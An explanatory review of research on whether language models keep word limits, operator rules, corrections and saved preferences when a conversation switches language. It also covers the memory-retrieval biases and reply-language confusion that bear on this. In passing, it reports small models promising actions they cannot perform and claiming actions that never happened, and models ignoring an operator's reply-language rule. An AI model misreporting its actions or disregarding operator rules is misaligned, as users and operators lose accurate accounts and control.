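# Do instructions and corrections still bind a language model after the conversation changes language?

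## What counts as a commitment, and what does a change of language change?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can converse in many languages, so a user who speaks several can switch between them at any point. By then, the company that runs the service and the user have usually set some rules, and the assistant may have agreed to others. Researchers have begun to measure whether the assistant still follows these rules after the switch.

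In an example from an experiment on language switching, a user asks an assistant in Spanish to explain some theories in at most four words each. The assistant does so, and the user then asks the next question in English without mentioning length. Most people would expect the next reply to be in English and still use at most four words per theory. The user chose the limit because of how much they wanted to read, and that has not changed.

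A commitment is anything settled earlier in the conversation that should constrain later replies, and the model retains it if a later reply still obeys it. In the example, the commitment should persist and the language of the reply may change. Other cases are less clear. A four-word limit is slightly stricter in Spanish than in English, since "teoría de la relatividad" takes four words and "theory of relativity" takes three. A request to use the formal "usted" has no exact English counterpart. An instruction to always answer in Spanish conflicts directly with answering an English question in English.

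Such language-bound rules seem to be a minority. *MultiChallenge* is a benchmark of long conversations in which a grader checks the final reply against a pass-or-fail criterion. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) translated it into Russian and had to adapt 44 of the 273 criteria, because those checked for a particular string of words. It kept the other 229 in English and applied them unchanged to the Russian replies. Of the 44, 21 concerned instructions that the model had to keep following and 20 concerned successive edits to a text. The proportions reflect what the benchmark's designers chose to include, and real users may give more language-bound instructions.

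OpenAI has published a similar norm in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), a February statement on adapting its products to particular countries. Localization may affect language or tone but may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". The norm is about facts, and OpenAI does not extend it to instructions such as a user's word limit. It also describes what the company intends, not how its models have been measured to behave.

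### Five kinds of commitment

| Kind | Example | Who sets it | Where it usually sits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator rule | "Discuss only our own products" | The business that deploys the model | The conversation text |
| User instruction | At most four words per theory | The user | The conversation text, sometimes a memory store |
| Correction | "The meeting is on Tuesday, not Monday" | The user, or a developer who alters the model | The conversation text, a memory store or the weights |
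| Assistant's promise | "I'll use metric units from now on" | The assistant | The conversation text, plus a tool if the promise must outlast the chat |
| Trained refusal | Declining to help build a weapon | The developer, during training | The weights |

Operators write their rules in a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. Developers usually train models to follow an operator's rule when a user's instruction conflicts with it, an arrangement known as the instruction hierarchy.

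Models have trouble with corrections even when the conversation stays in one language. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) measured eight models on tasks in four domains. Spreading a task over several messages lowered accuracy by an average of 36.3 percentage points compared with giving it all at once. On top of that, accuracy fell by 5.55 points when the user proposed a change and then confirmed it, and by 8.06 points when the user proposed a change and then dropped it. The losses were similar when the whole exchange was put in a single message, so distance between the correction and the answer cannot be the only cause. The best models did far better on code, where GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at or above 85% in every multi-message condition. To tell whether a switch to English made a model ignore a Spanish correction, we therefore need to know how often it would have ignored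 the correction without the switch.

An assistant may be unable to keep a promise from the start, before any change of language. A chatbot with no scheduler may reply "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it will not run tomorrow unless the user writes again. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a formal account in which a debtor owes a creditor an action once some condition holds, within some window of time, unless something releases the debtor. A promise is empty if, given the assistant's tools and the times at which it runs, there is no course of events in which it performs the action within the window. The assistant may lack the capability (it offers to email a summary but has no email tool), nothing may start it at the promised time, or the action may require a human colleague to whom it cannot assign work.

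When a suitable tool exists, Tang and colleagues also require the assistant to call it in the same turn as the promise, a condition they call anchoring. If an assistant has a reminder tool and says "I'll remind you at nine" without calling the tool, its promise is feasible but not anchored.

Small models often make empty promises. Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for later action to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of responses; 37.2% contained an empty promise and 8.7% reported an action that never happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, though it graded its own replies as the study's judge. The judge tends to flag too many failures, but the small models' failure rate is at least 31.5% by the strictest recount against human labels. When the small models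 had a scheduler, they did not call it for 7.6% of the promises that needed it.

A test of language switching should therefore use promises that were sound when the assistant made them. The safest are those that come due at the user's next message, such as "I'll keep every answer to four words", because the assistant is certain to run again then and needs no tool to keep them. Tang and colleagues count these separately and concentrate on promises that depend on a clock, an outside event or a later session.

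Their benchmark is in English and each test is a single turn, so it contains no language switch. The nearest multilingual work is *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 354 conversations in ten parallel language versions. Two of its four categories are instruction retention and self-coherence, meaning whether the assistant stays consistent with its earlier replies. Within a conversation, the experimenters vary speech versus transcript, while language differs only between the parallel versions. No published study appears to test whether an assistant keeps a promise it made in one language after the user switches to another.

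### Where a commitment sits, and what that predicts

*Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that at every turn the software sends the model the system prompt, all the earlier messages and the new one, and the model generates its reply from that whole text. The model has no running memory of the chat in the way a person does. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once, up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for Anthropic's larger models.

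Switching to English therefore doesn't delete anything from the input. The Spanish sentence with the four-word limit is still there when the English question arrives. If the model stops following the limit, the cause must be how it uses the text. It might read a rule less completely when the rule and the question are in different languages, or it might treat the new language as a sign that a new task has begun.

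There is some evidence for incomplete reading. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) examined how the language of a passage affects the answers that models draw from it. It found a pooled gap of 0.078 in its comprehension score, with a positive gap in each of five models. The gap did not shrink when the researchers cut the text down to the relevant paragraphs, so it was not caused by difficulty finding the right place in a long document. The most common decline was from a correct answer to a partial one. If models handle rules the way they handle passages, which is not a safe assumption, we would expect a model to keep part of a compound instruction after a language switch and drop the rest.

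Long conversations are an exception to "nothing is deleted". Anthropic notes that accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, that chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages first, and that its servers can replace earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, a process it calls compaction. A rule can be lost in that summary whatever language the user writes in next. If the summary of a Spanish conversation is written in English, any rule it keeps is now in English, even if the user is still writing in Spanish.

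Some commitments are kept in a memory store outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the service keeps saved memories separately from chats and does not retain every detail. It looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response, but does not search the user's history every time. OpenAI lists following stated preferences in later chats, such as a user being vegetarian, among the feature's aims. The software must fetch a stored rule before the model can follow it.

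Search software often favours text in the language of the query. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) tested this by retrieving the top 20 passages for each query from a multilingual pool, removing the correct ones and counting the languages of the rest. These irrelevant passages were still concentrated in the query's language. *All Languages Matter* (2026) studied rerankers, components that reorder search results before a model sees them, and found a preference for both the query's language and English. With one widely used reranker, about 60% of the candidate documents were in one of those two languages. Together, these biases predict that a rule saved in Spanish is least likely to be retrieved when the next question is in English, because English text then benefits from both. A rule saved in English should have some advantage even when the question is in Spanish.

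*Wontopos Tablet 2* (Kim, 2026), a company's test of its own commercial memory engine, measured how often the engine placed the right uncaptioned photograph among its first five results. The average over 14 languages was 91.4%, but Swahili reached only 53.0% and Telugu 64.0%. Adding English captions to the photographs made retrieval worse in the thirteen languages other than English, by 11.4 points on average. The test used photographs rather than rules, and none of these three measurements was made on ChatGPT's memory, so the prediction for stored preferences remains untested.

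Trained refusals are stored in the weights, the numerical parameters that training sets and that stay the same across conversations, so there is no text for the model to reread or for software to fetch. Whether a refusal holds depends on how well the training worked in the language of the current request. That probably depends on whether the language is high-resource or low-resource, meaning whether the training data contains much or little text in it. A refusal that is weak in Swahili should also be weak when the conversation starts in Swahili. So the switch may not be the cause of a failure that follows it, and only a matched conversation held entirely in Swahili can show whether it is.

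Research on unlearning, the attempt to remove information from a trained model, shows that a change to the weights can work in one language and fail in another. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) separated the directions in the weights that several languages share from smaller remainders specific to one language. Removing the shared directions made the model lose the facts across languages, while removing a language-specific remainder mainly affected that language. The experiments tested facts, not refusals, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a change confirmed in English also works in every other language.

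### Ways a conversation can change language

Four arrangements are easy to run together, and studies of one do not settle the others:

- In cross-turn language switching, the user writes one message in Spanish and the next in English. This is the four-word example.
- In code-switching, a single message mixes languages, as in "Explícame gravity en cuatro palabras". Linguists often use the word for switches between messages as well; here it means only mixing within one.
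- In full translation, the whole conversation takes place in the other language from the start, as in the Russian *MultiChallenge*. That shows how well a model follows rules in Russian, with no switch involved.
- A rule in one language can govern a task in another throughout, as when an operator writes the system prompt in English for customers who only ever write in Spanish.

Of these, switching between messages may be the most common when multilingual people type. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole (Papiamentu in Curaçao, Papiamento in Aruba) every day. English and Spanish are among the best-resourced languages and Dutch is one class below, but the Creole has so little text that major translation systems added it only in 2022 and 2024. Each student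 had two five-minute chats with either GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, one about university life and one about local food and culture. The researchers told the students they could write in any language and switch whenever they liked, and instructed the chatbot to reply in the language of the latest message.

Only 13 of the 479 messages mixed languages within the message, between 1.6% and 3.2% depending on the chat and the model. Switching between messages was more common, and 28% to 67% of students did it at least once across the four combinations of chat and model. In the chats about culture, students went back and forth between English and the Creole. The share of messages in the Creole or Spanish rose from 15% in the university chats to 24% in the culture chats, though the rise was statistically significant only among students who used GPT-5.5. So a user may well state a rule in English and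 move into a low-resource language a few messages later because the subject has turned to home.

Between 89% and 97% of the switches came right after the chatbot had asked a new question. This is weak evidence that new questions trigger switches, because the system prompt told the chatbot to end every turn with a question, so almost any switch would have followed one, as Bush and colleagues point out. The chatbot also opened every conversation in English, which probably raised the share of English, and 22 of the 64 people who began the study did not finish it. The study's design less easily explains why mixed messages were rare, but five minutes in a chat that the students knew was part of a study is limited evidence of how people write to an assistant over weeks of ordinary use.

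## Does an earlier instruction survive when the user switches language?

In the only direct test that appears to have been published, switching language made little difference to whether models kept to what the conversation had already settled, which they often failed to do either way. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) translated 182 English conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, and changed the language at the user's last message. The four-word limit on theories is one of their examples.

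### The experiment

Kim and colleagues took their conversations from two of the four categories in MultiChallenge, the pass-or-fail benchmark introduced above. Each conversation ends with a message that the model can answer properly only by using something from earlier. In 69 conversations, the user's first message gives an instruction that should hold until the end. In the other 113, the model has to remember facts about the user, such as a nut allergy mentioned several messages before the user asks for a dessert recipe. They left out the categories that test successive edits to a text and the assistant's consistency with its own earlier replies, so the results do not cover corrections or promises.

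Every conversation ran in four forms for each language: entirely in English, entirely in the other language, in English except for the last message, and in the other language except for a last message in English. The conversations have between 3 and 19 messages, with a median of 7.

Five models wrote the final reply: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Cohere's 2024 model Command R+. The earlier assistant replies were fixed text, which keeps the conditions comparable. It may also make the task easier, because where those replies obey the rule, a model can copy their format without consulting the rule.

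The translations in the language-switching study are fairly rough. Google Translate produced them, and GPT-4o-mini then changed 17.9% of the messages. Native speakers checked ten conversations each in Spanish and Chinese and gave the Spanish ones 4.1 out of 5 for meaning. Nobody checked the German or the Arabic. The Russian MultiChallenge team took more care, translating message by message and having experts verify everything. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* explains that a language model translating a whole conversation sometimes obeys the instructions inside it instead of translating them. GPT-4o-mini revised whole conversations, so it may have made the same error.

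### Which language the models answered in

Kim and colleagues first measured language fidelity, the share of replies written in the language of the user's latest message. When the conversation had been in English and the last message was in another language, all five models replied in the new language 88% to 99% of the time. When the conversation had been in another language and the last message was in English, the models differed widely in how often they switched to English rather than continuing in the earlier language. GPT-5 switched in 95.1% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 73.8%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 51.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 7.7% and Command R+ in 0.8%.

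The study calls GPT-5's behaviour query-following and that of Claude and Command R+ context-anchoring. The anchoring label only partly fits Claude, which switched out of English fairly readily when the user did. In switches between two foreign languages, Claude's fidelity was 81.3% from Spanish to Arabic but only 19.2% from Arabic to Spanish, and 64.3% from Chinese to German but 35.2% from German to Chinese. Fidelity therefore varied with both the language pair and the direction of the switch, for reasons nobody has established. Kim and colleagues suggest that training a model to be consistent, and to resist going along with whatever the user does, might produce anchoring, but they did not test this.

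Conversation length affected some models. Gemini answered the English question in English in 82.4% of short conversations (up to five messages) and 60.9% of long ones (eleven or more). GPT-5 stayed above 93% at every length.

The researchers then tried to fix this with the system prompt "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message," but it had almost no effect. After a switch back to English, Claude's fidelity fell from 7.7% to 7.1%, Command R+'s from 0.8% to 0.7%, and GPT-5's from 95.1% to 94.0%.

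That sentence is an operator rule, so this is also the study's clearest case of a model breaking a commitment. Claude violated the rule in about 93% of the conversations where the user returned to English. It is hard to attribute the violations to the switch, though, because a model would comply with the rule in a single-language conversation even if the rule had no effect on it. We therefore can't tell whether the rule stopped working at the switch or never worked. Kim and colleagues also tested only one wording.

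### Whether they still did what the user had asked

For the second measure, task accuracy, GPT-4o judged whether each reply met the benchmark's criterion for that conversation. Most of these criteria do not depend on language. For example, a Spanish answer to an English question passes if it uses at most four words per theory. Claude's low fidelity therefore does not necessarily lower its accuracy.

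Kim and colleagues conclude that accuracy is stable across the conditions. They ran significance tests on the effect of conversation length on fidelity but none on accuracy, so their conclusion is based on the percentages below. The foreign-language figures are averages over the four languages.

| Model | All English | All foreign | English, then foreign | Foreign, then English | Average switch effect |
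| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 52.5 | −2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.4 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.4 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.9 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50.0 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 37.7 | −5 |
| Command R+ | 15.9 | 11.3 | 15.0 | 11.4 | 0 |

The last column is not in the study but is calculated from its figures. A switch effect is the rate of obeying a commitment after a switch minus the rate in a matched conversation without a switch. Here the rate is task accuracy, which also covers the memory conversations. Each switched conversation has two possible matches, one in each language, so the column gives the average of the two switched conditions minus the average of the two unswitched ones. Any general weakness in the foreign language then affects both averages equally.

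Comparing the switched conversations only with the English ones overstates the effect of switching. DeepSeek scores 50.0% in English and 37.7% when a foreign-language conversation ends with an English question. But it scores only 40.3% when the whole conversation is foreign, so 9.7 of the 12.3 points are lost without any switch. Claude's drop from 54.4% to 49.9% has the same explanation, since it scores even lower when the whole conversation is foreign.

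GPT-5, by contrast, does slightly better in all-foreign conversations than in all-English ones. A final switch to English lowers its score from 58.7% to 52.5%, which is also below its all-English score. The drop appears in all four languages, from 2.7 points in German to 8.2 in Spanish.

The 6.2-point gap is well outside the variation expected from noise. The researchers ran GPT-5 three times on the Spanish conversations with an English ending, and the mean score was 50.2%, with a standard deviation of about half a point. Only 66.5% of the conversations received the same verdict in all three runs, so the close agreement of the totals is partly luck. That rate of disagreement implies that two identical runs in one language would typically differ by about 3.5 points, and that averages over four languages would differ by a little under 2. But when the researchers repeated the condition with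 the extra system prompt, GPT-5 scored about 55%, which reduces the gap to 3.6 points. They did not repeat the all-foreign baseline. GPT-5 probably loses a few points when the user returns to English, and it loses none when the user leaves English.

The claim of stability fits Gemini 3 Pro best, since its four scores lie within 1.3 points of each other. DeepSeek's average effect of −5 may reflect something other than switching. The model does clearly better when everything is in English than in any other condition, as we would expect if a foreign history or a foreign question alone lowered its score nearly as much as an entirely foreign conversation. The English baseline is also a single run of 182 conversations used in every calculation in the last column, so a lucky score there would by itself produce a negative number. Command R+ passes so few conversations to begin with that its score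 has little room to fall.

The language of the reply also complicates the comparison. After a switch back to English, Claude and Command R+ nearly always kept replying in the foreign language, so they rarely had to apply a rule given in Spanish to an English answer. GPT-5 had to do so almost every time and showed the clearest drop. However, Gemini changed language in about three quarters of its replies and showed no drop, so the change of language may not explain GPT-5's result. Comparing the accuracy of replies that changed language with that of replies that did not would help test this, but the published tables do not allow it.

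Grading may explain part of GPT-5's drop. The 21 instruction criteria that the Russian team had to adapt check for exact words, such as a required opening phrase. Kim and colleagues don't describe adapting such criteria. If a user asks in Spanish for every reply to begin with a certain Spanish phrase and then asks a question in English, it is unclear whether the reply should open with that phrase or its English equivalent. A strict judge with an English criterion may reject a sensible choice. GPT-5's drop of 6.2 points is about 11 conversations out of 182, so disagreements over 21 criteria could account for much of it.

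A larger problem is that the tables pool the 69 instruction conversations with the 113 memory ones. GPT-5's pooled loss could mean a drop of about 16 points on instructions, if the whole loss fell there, or no drop on them, if it all fell on the memory conversations. Kim and colleagues have released their code and data, so a rerun could separate the categories, but nobody appears to have published one, either on these five models, which date from 2024 or 2025, or on newer ones.

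The experiment also covers a narrow range of switches. German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic are all high-resource languages, and each conversation changes language only once, at the very end. The students whom Bush and colleagues observed switched in both directions and into a Creole with very little written text. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations, describes keeping context across languages and turns as far harder than answering a single non-English question, and warns that models often lose track of what earlier words refer to. That is more pessimistic than these results support, since accuracy did not collapse after a single switch involving well-resourced languages. There are no figures for Papiamentu or Swahili.

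### Instructions and corrections lost without a switch

Even in English, with no switch, Gemini 3 Pro failed 28.6% of these conversations and GPT-5 failed 42.9%. Both rates are much larger than any plausible switch effect in the table. MultiChallenge is difficult by design, so these rates overstate how often an ordinary user would see a failure, but other evidence suggests that models drop instructions for reasons unrelated to language. In a sample of 2,500 responses from a company's internal AI platform, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* attributed 37.9% of failures to broken instructions, including formatting rules, and only 5.0% to the choice of language.

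Simple instructions in short conversations seem fairly likely to survive. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, began from 18 public accounts by people who had built software with AI tools. Some of them reported that the tool had dropped a rule they had established. One had told it to store currency amounts as whole numbers, and the next version of the program did so, but a later one did not. These users tended to blame regeneration, in which the tool rewrites a whole file to change part of it.

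To test that explanation, Sato ran a four-message conversation twenty times, ten with Claude Sonnet 5 and ten with ChatGPT 5.5:

1. The user asks for a small shopping-cart program.
2. The user says that all amounts of money must be whole numbers of the smallest unit, such as cents.
3. The user asks for an unrelated feature, a list of the three most expensive items.
4. The user asks to see the full program.

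Sato excluded incomplete records, one trial in which the model broke the rule at first and corrected itself one message later, and two in which it only asserted that the rule still held. The model kept the rule in all 15 remaining trials, including seven in which it rewrote the entire program at the third step. In ten further trials, the third message asked for a thorough reorganisation of the code. Eight were usable, and the model kept the rule in all eight.

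Regeneration alone does not reliably cause the loss. The samples were small, however, and the 95% upper limits on the loss rate are 18% in the main test and 31% in the reorganisation test. Conditions were also close to ideal, because the rule had a message to itself, it was only two messages old, and the program was a single file of 40 to 100 lines. In the public accounts, people had often set their rules tens or hundreds of messages earlier, in projects with many files. The rule in these tests is also easier to keep than a word limit, because once the program stores money in cents, the model can preserve the rule by leaving those lines alone.

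Corrections can fail in at least two ways. The model may follow a correction at first but less reliably in later replies. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested voice assistants by having a user ask for an angry tone in the first message and a sad one in the second. GPT-4o complied 82.0% of the time straight after the change, but only 40.0% of the time two replies later. Google's Gemini Live kept to the new style more consistently. The model may also disregard the correction from the start. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* describes models that continue their earlier line of reasoning despite a correction or new data from the user.

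Inertia shows up in the first reply after the correction, but drift may take several replies to appear. Kim and colleagues graded only the first reply after a language switch, so their experiment would have missed any gradual weakening of a rule.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?*, a November 2026 benchmark with ten parallel language versions, has the most data on corrections in languages other than English. Of its 354 conversations, 95 test instruction retention and 100 test revisions that the user makes along the way, such as "5 sticks of butter, make that 10, actually stick with 5". Each conversation stays in one language, so the scores don't measure whether instructions or corrections survive a switch.

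Even so, they make a useful baseline. Working from written transcripts, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 91.0% of the instruction-retention criteria in English and between 82.7% and 88.1% in the other nine languages. On revisions it met 91.6% in English and between 89.8% and 93.0% elsewhere. Gemini 3.8 Flash also retained instructions best in English, at 80.6%, while its revision scores in the other languages stayed within about two points of its English score of 90.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Omni retained instructions about as well in Spanish as in English (88.8% and 88.1%) but reached only 76.3% in Thai. How well these models follow a correction therefore varies less with the language of the conversation than how well they retain a standing instruction. One possible reason is that a revision usually concerns a concrete value, such as a number of sticks of butter, whereas an instruction often concerns the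 form of the whole reply. Imperfect translation could also cause part of the gap.

These percentages count individual criteria, and a conversation may have several. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied every criterion in only 63.0% of conversations on average, so a user who cares about all of their instructions will see failures more often than they would expect from the higher percentages.

The benchmark's comparison of text with speech is also relevant to switching, because it changes the form of earlier messages but not their content. Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 passed 64.0% of conversations when given transcripts and 32.4% when the user's messages were audio. Replacing only the earlier messages with the model's own transcripts raised the audio score by 20.1 points, while replacing only the latest one raised it by 6.2. This may be partly because the earlier messages contain more audio. DeepSeek's results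 in the switching experiment suggest a similar pattern. It scored 37.7% with a foreign history and an English question, and 42.9% with an English history and a foreign question. Models may have more trouble with a rule given in speech or a foreign language than with a question given that way, but the pattern isn't universal, since Qwen3.8 Omni scored almost as well with speech as with text.

### When the rule is in stored memory

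Software usually looks for a rule saved from an earlier chat by searching with a query based on the new message, and that query may be in a different language from the rule. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this kind of search finds commitments saved in another language. The closest evidence concerns research agents, programs that search a collection of documents several times before answering a question.

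*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts an English benchmark called BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs difficult questions with a fixed collection of documents. Some of the documents support the answer, and others only look relevant. The researchers kept the 830 questions and answers in English and translated the supporting documents into eleven languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For some questions, they left the documents in English as a reference.

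The strongest combination was the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model with a multilingual search component, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Its accuracy fell from 64.70% on the original collection to 42.29% when each question's evidence was in a single assigned language. It scored 48.80% when the researchers instead scattered the documents at random across all twelve languages, including English. In the single-language setting, the agent ran more searches per question than it did originally (an average of 34.9, up from 28.5), but they returned a smaller share of the supporting documents (53.8%, down from 72.8%).

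Lu and colleagues also gave three other agents all the supporting documents directly, to separate finding the evidence from using it. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the "translated" setting, each question is assigned a single language.

| Agent | Must search, original | Must search, translated | Has documents, original | Has documents, translated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.89 | 11.93 | 90.36 | 77.59 |
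| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.07 | 15.18 | 94.70 | 85.28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.55 | 17.95 | 93.86 | 89.16 |

Translation lowered these agents' scores by 5 to 13 points when they were given the documents, and by 21 to 23 points when they had to search for them. A rule stated earlier in the same chat resembles a document the agent was given, whereas a rule in a memory store resembles one it has to find. We should therefore expect switching languages to weaken stored rules more than rules in the current conversation.

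How much more is hard to say. A personal memory store may hold only a few dozen short notes, and finding one of them should be far easier than finding several documents in a large collection with deliberate distractors. The benchmark also tests only English questions with evidence in other languages. The bias towards English described in the previous section could make it easier to find English evidence for a question in another language.

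In another respect, commitments are harder to find than evidence. A research agent searches for documents on a given subject, but an English question about relativity gives an assistant no particular reason to look for a note about word limits, because the two have no subject in common. Better multilingual search would not solve that. The simplest remedy is to put general rules like this into the model's input in every chat, and the remaining question is then the one that Kim and colleagues tested. Search across languages matters most for rules tied to a topic. If a user has saved "soy vegetariano" ("I'm vegetarian") and later asks in English for a dinner recipe, the note and the request are related in meaning but have no words in common.

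The type of search matters a lot in such cases. With BM25, a standard method that matches words, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 45.06% to 17.47% when the evidence was in another language. Methods that compare meanings do better, but only if they were trained on the languages involved. In the test of the Tablet 2 memory engine, Sunwoo Kim found that an English-trained system of this kind placed the right photograph in its first five results for 91.0% of English queries and 4.7% of Russian ones.

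The agents in the cross-lingual benchmark also became worse at judging their own answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and how often it is right, rose from 11.9% to 19.4% when each question's evidence was in a single assigned language. An assistant that fails to retrieve a saved rule may have even less evidence that its answer is wrong, because the new conversation may not indicate that the rule exists. The user would then get a fluent, ordinary-looking recipe that contains meat.

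## Can a model be told which language to answer in and keep to it?

A word limit means roughly the same thing after the user switches language, but an instruction about language itself may not. Suppose a user writes "answer only in English", receives several English replies, and then sends a message in Korean. The right reply depends on what the user wants, and there are at least three possibilities:

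- The Korean message is a breach. The user is practising English, wanted both sides to stick to it, and slipped. The model should answer in English and might mention the plan.
- The Korean message is a revision. The user wanted English for a work task and has now moved on to a personal question. The model should answer in Korean.
- The Korean message is neither, because the rule only ever covered the replies. The user types faster in Korean but needs English text to paste into a report. The model should answer in English without comment.

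English seems the better default after an explicit rule, because the literal wording and two of the three readings call for it. If the conversation has merely happened to be in English so far, there is no rule to break, and the model should normally switch to Korean when the user does. Bush and colleagues warn that when a system settles on a language early and keeps it all session, the language is fixed before the user has chosen one.

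Always answering in the language of the latest message doesn't work. In one chat, a student wrote in Papiamentu, the local Creole, and the chatbot replied in Spanish, although its system prompt told it to match the student's language. The student then wrote, in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" A model that followed the system prompt literally would have answered in English.

If the rule comes from an operator, a user's switch to another language is no evidence of what the operator wanted. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models, discusses the operator instruction "speak only in formal English" and advises operators who want English whatever language the user writes in to add "even if users request or talk in a different language". An operator and a user who explicitly demand different languages are a separate problem, covered later.

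### Wrong language, right answer

Language confusion is a model's failure to write in the language the user wants. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) distinguished three levels. A model may answer an Arabic question entirely in English, write some lines in Arabic and others in English, or drop a single English word into an Arabic sentence.

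The benchmark covers 15 languages. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of those replies that also contain no stray words. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR), which is low if either rate is low. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic questions in English and the last one in Arabic with no stray words, its WPR is 100%, but its overall score is about 2%.

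In 2024, some widely used models often failed to reply in the language of the question, which is the easiest version of the task. Llama 3 70B had an average line-level pass rate (LPR) of 46.0%, though its successor Llama 3.1 reached 99.0%, about the same as GPT-4o. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, GPT-4o scored 92.4% and Llama 3.1 scored 81.4%.

The two 2024 versions of Command R+ scored 91.2% and 95.4% on that second task, so the model could follow instructions about language. In the language-switching experiment, however, it ignored the instruction to answer in the language of the user's latest message. One likely reason is that the benchmark names the language in the message the model is answering, whereas in the experiment the model had to infer it after a conversation in another language.

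A reply in the wrong language can still be correct, and automatic grading may miss this. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence that told the model to ignore it before each of 500 English trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B still used Hindi script in 58.2% of its replies, while four other small models did so in at most 1.2%.

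When the Hindi sentence was added, the share of Llama's replies that the grading software counted as confident errors rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. But the software looked for answers in Latin letters, so it marked "Oregon" wrong when the model wrote it in Hindi script. The researchers read the 148 Hindi-script replies to questions that the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and found that 120 were still correct. Counting such replies as correct lowers the error rate to 47.0%, so most of the apparent rise came from the change of script.

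A reply can keep to a word limit but break a rule about which language to use, or the reverse, so a test should score the two separately. *LinguaMap* (2026) similarly records whether answers to questions in six languages are in the intended language, regardless of whether they are correct.

### Working out the language from a mixed request

Users who mix languages rarely say which one they want the reply in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that only 45 specified the reply language, many of them translation requests. Their benchmark tests how well models infer which language the user wants in the remaining cases.

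In the simple half of the benchmark, each question mixes two languages in one sentence, as in "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?" (a warm-up set). The reply should be in the language that supplies the grammar, here English. In the complex half, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in the other. The reply should be in the language of the instruction if the request is to explain or summarise the text, and in the language of the text if the request is to edit or continue it. Native speakers checked the expected reply languages, and the researchers kept only items on which at least two annotators agreed.

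The five models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, chose the expected language for 60.9% to 85.8% of the simple prompts and 57.9% to 68.0% of the complex ones. When the prompt named the language, all five used it almost every time. They could write in either language, but without that instruction they often picked the wrong one.

Most of the errors were replies in another language when the model should have used English. When prompts had English grammar with Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro replied in English 21.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 24.4%, whereas the models replied in Korean more than 99% of the time when prompts had Korean grammar with English nouns. Their choice of language correlated with two superficial cues, the proportion of each script in the prompt and the language of its last word. Script can't fully explain the bias, because it also appeared with Indonesian, which uses the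 same alphabet as English.

Asking the models to reason first about which language to use often made them worse at answering in the right one. Over 92% of replies were in the language the model had chosen while reasoning, so the mistake was usually that it had chosen the wrong language.

Oh and colleagues then put the selection rules in a system prompt. On the prompts with English grammar, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 21.7% to 96.5% and GPT-5.1's only to 41.5%, and it lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. Together with the Command R+ results, this suggests that an operator should name the language where possible, since instructions on how to choose one work much less reliably.

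Their other remedy was to train OLMo 3.1 to prefer replies in the expected language, using direct preference optimization. They generated 1,079 mixed prompts and, for each one, paired a reply in the expected language with one in the other language. The table shows the percentage of replies in the expected language.

| Test prompts | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English grammar, Korean words | 57.4 | 66.3 |
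| Korean grammar, English words | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| English grammar, Chinese words | 32.5 | 49.1 |

The training data contained only simple Korean–English prompts, so the gain on Chinese is encouraging. Still, the model answered a third of the prompts with English grammar and Korean words in the wrong language, and results got worse in one complex setting. *TLPO* (2026) describes a general risk of training on whole replies, which is that a rejected reply may contain valid information that the model then learns to avoid. This risk is obvious when a reply is wrong only in its language.

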